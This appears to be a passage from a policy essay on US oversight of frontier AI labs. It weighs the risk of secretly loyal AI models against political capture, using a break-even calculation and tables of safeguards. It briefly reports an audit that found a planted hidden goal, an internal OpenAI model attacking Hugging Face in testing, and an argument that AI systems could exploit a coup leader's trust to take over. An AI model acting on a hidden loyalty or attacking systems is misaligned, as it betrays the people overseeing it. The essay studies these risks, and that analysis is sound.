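Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects, not government officials, are the most likely source of secret loyalties. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists foreign states as another possible source, and its author expects several of them to have covert access to American labs by the time AI research is automated. Government security oversight could protect against both, so weakening it too much might replace political control by officials with control by project leaders or foreign states.

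Finding a hidden loyalty requires deep access to the model. Dillingham and colleagues report that when researchers planted a secret goal in a model, auditors found it only if they had the weights and training data. A team that could only question the model failed. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, another version of Dillingham and colleagues' essay, calls evaluation "dual-use" because the access that reveals a model's loyalties also lets officials shape them. It therefore proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress rather than the executive branch.

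Until Congress acts, Dillingham and colleagues want independent researchers to start auditing public models. This is worth doing, but the failed audit suggests that outside researchers would miss a well-hidden loyalty. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are better placed to find one, if someone asks them to look for it.

A commenter on the Forethought report described a cynical outcome in which leaders guard against coups by installing their "own allies to supervise (or lead) AI labs". A monitor who answers only to the president could become one of those allies.

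Restricting a model for security reasons can also concentrate power. *The coup that arrived early* considers Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in light of the warning about exclusive access. It calls the decision defensible but says the closed network of partners was the opposite of the openness that Davidson and colleagues recommend. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* relays a report that officials would approve customers for the GPT-5.6 preview one at a time. This might keep the model away from criminals, but it would also let officials decide which companies, and potentially which of their critics, could use the best tools.

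### Whether powers grow once officials have them

In 2024 some AI governance researchers predicted what they called *soft nationalization*, in which the US government would gradually gain control over the labs through measures such as reporting duties, security clearances, resident officials, board seats and golden shares. They expected national security worries to drive each step, with full government ownership only as a last resort. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* likewise considers outright nationalization too clumsy to be realistic, particularly if advanced AI arrives soon.

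The direction of that forecast looks right so far. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the government's AI Safety Institute and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* notes that less than a year later the same body was preparing to review models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. The export-control order against Anthropic followed in June 2026.

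Leicht describes a ratchet in which officials overreach after each shock, critics push them back to a milder restriction, and the milder restriction stays. He expects the June order on early access to work this way, although it is formally voluntary. Once the National Security Agency sees models first, its staff may "slow-roll the evals" rather than openly block a release. Secrecy then strengthens their position, because they can say that outsiders lack the information to do the job.

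There is evidence against the ratchet too. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on Anthropic's models after 18 days, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has cut its routine inspections. Leicht himself cites the Crypto Wars, in which governments tried and failed to control encryption. But he thinks AI is easier to control than encryption because it depends on large data centres and on investors who need the government's goodwill.

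Models have become more dangerous over the same period that officials' powers have grown, so the growth alone is not evidence of abuse. A better test is whether officials give up a power when the danger passes. The record on this is mixed. The formal order against Anthropic ended, but Leicht doubts that any sensible developer will now release a frontier model without asking the government first.

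The difficulty of repealing a power counts against granting strong authority now and fixing it later. Congress needs the president's signature to repeal a power, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto, so a president who benefits from the power can usually keep it.

### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how the disagreement depends on a few guesses. Here *political capture* means that officials use oversight to control what models say or whom they serve. The terms are:

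- *p*, the chance of a catastrophe without oversight;
- *s*, the share of that chance that oversight removes;
- *H*, the harm of a catastrophe;
- *k*, the chance that oversight leads to political capture;
- *h*, the harm of capture.

Without oversight, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. With it, the expected harm is *p* × (1 − *s*) × *H* + *k* × *h*. Oversight is therefore worth having as long as *k* stays below

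*p* × *s* × *H* ÷ *h*.

For illustration, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5%, oversight removes 30% of that chance, a catastrophe does 100 units of harm, and capture does 10. Oversight then breaks even at a 15% chance of capture (0.05 × 0.3 × 100 ÷ 10).

In this example, adding a safeguard halves the chance of capture but makes oversight a tenth weaker, so oversight removes 27% of the risk instead of 30%. The table gives the expected harm in each case.

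| Chance of capture without the safeguard | No oversight | Oversight alone | Oversight with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.00 | **3.70** | 3.75 |
| 10% | 5.00 | 4.50 | **4.15** |
| 20% | 5.00 | 5.50 | **4.65** |
| 30% | **5.00** | 6.50 | 5.15 |

The safeguard raises the break-even chance of capture from 15% to 27% (15% × 0.9 ÷ 0.5). If the original chance of capture is below 3%, the safeguard loses more through weaker security than it gains through protection against capture. Above 27%, even safeguarded oversight does more harm than good. Between 3% and 27%, safeguarded oversight is the best of the three choices.

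Starting with access alone would let people learn more about the chance of capture before they grant the power to block models, but the delay would increase expected harm. Suppose the 5% risk is spread evenly over five years and access alone removes only 10% of it. Waiting two years to add the blocking power would then add 0.4 units of expected harm, as much as a 4-percentage-point rise in the chance of capture.

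The results depend heavily on the guesses. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% gets a break-even chance of capture of 60% for unsafeguarded oversight, while someone who puts it at 1% gets 3%. The harm of capture matters just as much. If capture were as bad as a catastrophe, the original 15% break-even chance would fall to 1.5%. If capture did only one unit of harm, even certain capture would not justify refusing oversight.

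Capture also varies in severity. Suppose oversight brings a 20% chance of slanted answers, which do 1 unit of harm, and a 0.5% chance of a secret loyalty, which does 100 units. The expected harm is 0.2 units from slanted answers and 0.5 from the secret loyalty. On those figures, people worried about catastrophe should care more about finding secret loyalties than about officials' remarks on a chatbot's tone, even though the remarks are far more common.

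### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats catastrophe and capture as separate, but they may have the same cause. A monitor the president chose for loyalty may also overlook a real danger at a lab the president likes. If captured oversight gives no protection, the break-even chance falls from 15% to about 13%. It falls further if capture makes a catastrophe more likely.

Commenters on the Forethought report debated whether a human takeover might instead prevent an AI takeover. Suppose a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value, an AI takeover would destroy all of it, and the human takeover would end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. Anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover above 10% should then apparently prefer the human one. The best reply was that a coup leader has to trust his AI systems and cannot easily use people to check them, since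 most people oppose him. If those systems have aims of their own, this gives them an excellent opportunity to take over. The race between countries might also continue.

That reply seems persuasive, and the suggestion that a human takeover is only a tenth as bad is open to dispute. The Forethought post repeats an earlier argument that one person ruling the whole world might be worse than AI ruling it.

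Oversight also depends on public trust. If half the country came to believe that cyber testing was a cover for political control, a later Congress might abolish it, and lab employees might stop reporting faults. This could happen even if overseers had behaved perfectly, so they need to be able to demonstrate their good conduct.

Finally, *k* should include only the chance of capture that a new law adds beyond what officials' existing informal pressure already creates. A law that also limited this pressure might reduce the total chance of capture while strengthening oversight, in which case there would be no tradeoff.

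### Which safeguards to adopt first

A safeguard that cuts capture by a share *a* and oversight strength by a share *b* is worth having when the chance of capture exceeds *b* ÷ *a* times the break-even chance. The next table applies this rule to each of the main safeguards separately, using the break-even chance of 15%. The percentages are guesses to show how to compare safeguards, because nobody has measured them.

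| Safeguard | Cost to security | Strength lost | Capture cut | Worth adding if the chance of capture exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of orders and requests | Nearly free | 1% | 20% | 0.75% |
| Ban on viewpoint orders | Nearly free | 1% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Closed remit | Moderate | 10% | 40% | 3.75% |
| Separate decision-maker | Moderate | 10% | 30% | 5% |
| Court approval before a block | Costly | 40% | 50% | 12% |

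A register creates some paperwork for officials, but it can also clear those whom critics wrongly accuse. A ban on viewpoint orders sacrifices almost no security because such orders do little for it. The ban is hard to enforce, however, so its effect in the table is smaller than the register's. People who worry about catastrophe have little reason to oppose either measure, even if they think capture is unlikely.

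The moderate safeguards weaken oversight, because a closed remit can leave out a new danger and a separate decision-maker takes time. Careful drafting can reduce this loss, for example by letting the agency add to the remit temporarily.

Court approval weakens security most when a model is already causing harm, so Congress could require it only for orders that block a release. But an unreleased model can also do damage while a judge deliberates. The OpenAI system that attacked Hugging Face was an internal model in testing.

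Combining safeguards brings diminishing returns. A safeguard that halves the chance of capture but weakens oversight by a tenth is worth adding if that chance is above 3%. A second, identical safeguard is worth adding only if the chance before either was added was above 5.4%. The second may reduce the remaining chance by less than half if the same president can disable both.

Congress can also reduce the harm of capture by restricting how the government uses AI. Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons at home and stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk to analyse it. Forethought suggests logging the government's use of AI and training government systems to follow the law, not just instructions. If such rules halved the harm of capture, the break-even chance would double from 15% to 30%, and the monitors would keep all their power over a dangerous lab. The rules might slow the armed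 forces somewhat, a drawback Forethought takes seriously.

### Emergency powers and expiry dates

Letting an agency act first in an emergency, under an order that soon lapses unless a court upholds it, recovers much of the oversight strength lost by requiring prior court approval. If this exception reduced the loss from 40% to 10%, and the approval requirement still cut capture by 40%, the requirement would be worth adding when the chance of capture was above 3.75%, rather than above 12%.

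The obvious way to abuse emergency powers is to declare one emergency after another. Leicht's ratchet suggests that officials would be tempted to do this, since each new incident gives them a fresh reason. Congress could limit each lab's total emergency days per year and require a vote to exceed the limit. A real crisis might last longer than that, but Congress would probably vote to extend the limit for a crisis that serious.

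A sunset clause ends the power itself, not just a particular order. A president who wants to keep the power then has to persuade Congress to renew it, whereas without the clause, opponents would have to persuade Congress to repeal it. Forethought proposes sunset clauses, together with outside audits, for any AI project that the government runs. A sunset clause would also suit a monitoring statute. If the power to block models expired every four years, a few months after each inauguration, every president who wanted it would have to ask Congress to renew it and answer for how officials had used it.

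Sunset clauses have often disappointed civil libertarians. Leicht cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress rushed through after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as a warning about legislating in a panic. Congress set expiry dates for several of the law's surveillance powers, then made most of those powers permanent in 2006. An expiry date therefore works best if Congress has new information by then, such as a public register and an audit of every order.

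A lapse could also come at a dangerous moment. To limit that risk, only the power to block models should expire. The labs' duties to protect their weights, report incidents and admit evaluators could continue, so that some oversight would remain if Congress deadlocked.

### Alliances with free-speech groups

Leicht thinks people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up could form a coalition, since both distrust concentrated power. He thinks safety advocates should expect a security agency to sacrifice safety to short-term politics, and accelerationists should expect it to undervalue the technology's benefits. Forethought wants a broader, nonpartisan group of AI safety advocates, constitutional lawyers, civil liberties organisations and defence experts.

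An alliance with free-speech groups would give safety advocates partners who know how to sue the government and who notice when a security power begins to affect speech. Safety advocates could help those groups judge whether an official's technical reason for delaying a model makes sense. Groups on both the left and right objected to the FTC's draft on AI accuracy, which suggests that a ban on viewpoint orders could also attract support from both.

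The alliance would be harder to hold together on other questions. Forethought calls the federal requirement that government AI be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral "great" and suggests putting a refined version into statute. Many free-speech advocates would want to know who decides what counts as neutral. Some would also oppose any power to block a model, even if Congress limited it carefully, while many safety advocates regard that power as the law's main purpose.

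The allies could begin with a bill that creates the register, bans viewpoint orders, and applies both measures to the informal powers officials already use. Free-speech groups would get protection even if Congress never created a monitor. Safety advocates would give up almost no security, and officials would begin building the record of restraint that supporters of access want to see first. But safety advocates should not agree to wait for that record before seeking stronger powers, because a dangerous model may arrive before the record is established.
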